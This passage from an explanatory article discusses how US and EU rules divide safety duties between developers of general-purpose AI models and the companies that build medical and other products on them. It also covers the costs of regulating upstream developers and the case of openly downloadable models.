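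### What US rules on frontier models cover

American laws on the most advanced models do little about faults of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the incident involves the model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight or escaping control. A fault that injured one patient in each of 100 hospitals would not meet that definition.

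The law requires developers to state a new model's intended uses and general restrictions, which a product builder could read, but it doesn't require them to list everyday failures. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is also aimed at catastrophic harm. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and gave developers no duty to warn product builders.

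A separate California law, in force since January 2026, matters more in lawsuits. The law stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that another company was at fault.

### Objections to regulating upstream

Some checks take much less work if the model developer does them. To have a good chance of seeing the one-in-5,000 fault, a company must check 15,000 summaries. If 100 product makers each did this, they would check 1.5 million in all, while the developer could check 15,000 once for each version of its model. Each maker would still have to test its own product. Regulating developers could also be costly, especially if it leads them to avoid medicine.

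Williams and colleagues think it is sensible to start with upstream developers because they are generally well resourced. The companies that adapt their models are far more numerous. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Rules covering all these companies would be expensive to enforce and would burden small firms most.

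Rules on developers can also hurt small firms, depending on what the rules require. Williams and colleagues list possible duties that range from sharing information about a model's limitations to vetting customers and restricting how much they may modify it. They warn that a developer made responsible for its customers' changes might restrict those changes too much. A hospital software company could then be unable to train a model on its own notes, even if that would make the summaries safer. Information duties carry much less of this risk, and they may help with accidents such as words dropped from medical notes. Their paper suggests that up-to-date information along the supply chain may reduce accidental harm, while preventing catastrophic misuse may require extensive testing of some models.

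Openly downloadable models are harder to regulate because, as with IPnet, the developer cannot recall or correct downloaded copies. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to inform product builders, unless the model poses systemic risk. But the later duty to make a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system does cover suppliers of open general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer would make an agreement with a company that downloaded its model without telling it, though a licence might serve as one.

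An open model's developer can still publish and update a list of known faults with little effort, even without knowing who has a copy. A company with its own copy may also be better able to find and reduce the risks of its modifications than one that can only send requests to a hosted model, as Williams and colleagues point out. If the summariser's maker has a copy, it can retrain the model to keep every "no", and nobody upstream can change that copy without the maker knowing.

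Another objection is that developers cannot foresee every use, and whether a fault is dangerous depends on the use. This is a good reason not to ask a developer to certify that its model is safe for summarising allergy records. It is a weaker reason not to ask for a warning that the model sometimes drops words from long texts, because the developer can give that warning without knowing what the texts are about. The device maker can then work out what the fault means for patients.

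Dividing duties between two companies could also let each assume that the other has checked. Under the American system, the device maker is clearly responsible, even for parts it cannot examine. Williams and colleagues describe a possible way to keep divided duties clear. The upstream developer would argue, with evidence, that its model is safe enough within stated limits, and would say how much modification takes the model outside them. A company could rely on the developer's work unless it went beyond those limits, in which case it would have to do its own.

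The EU already has a boundary of this kind. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Most companies that adapt a model for hospitals use far less.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers, some duties on upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification, and direct rules for downstream developers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They worry mainly that customers will strip out a model's safeguards or make it more dangerous, though they found few verified cases of real harm from such changes. In medicine, by contrast, companies that build devices on a model already answer to a regulator in both Europe and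 the United States, but in the United States the developer that supplies the model usually does not.
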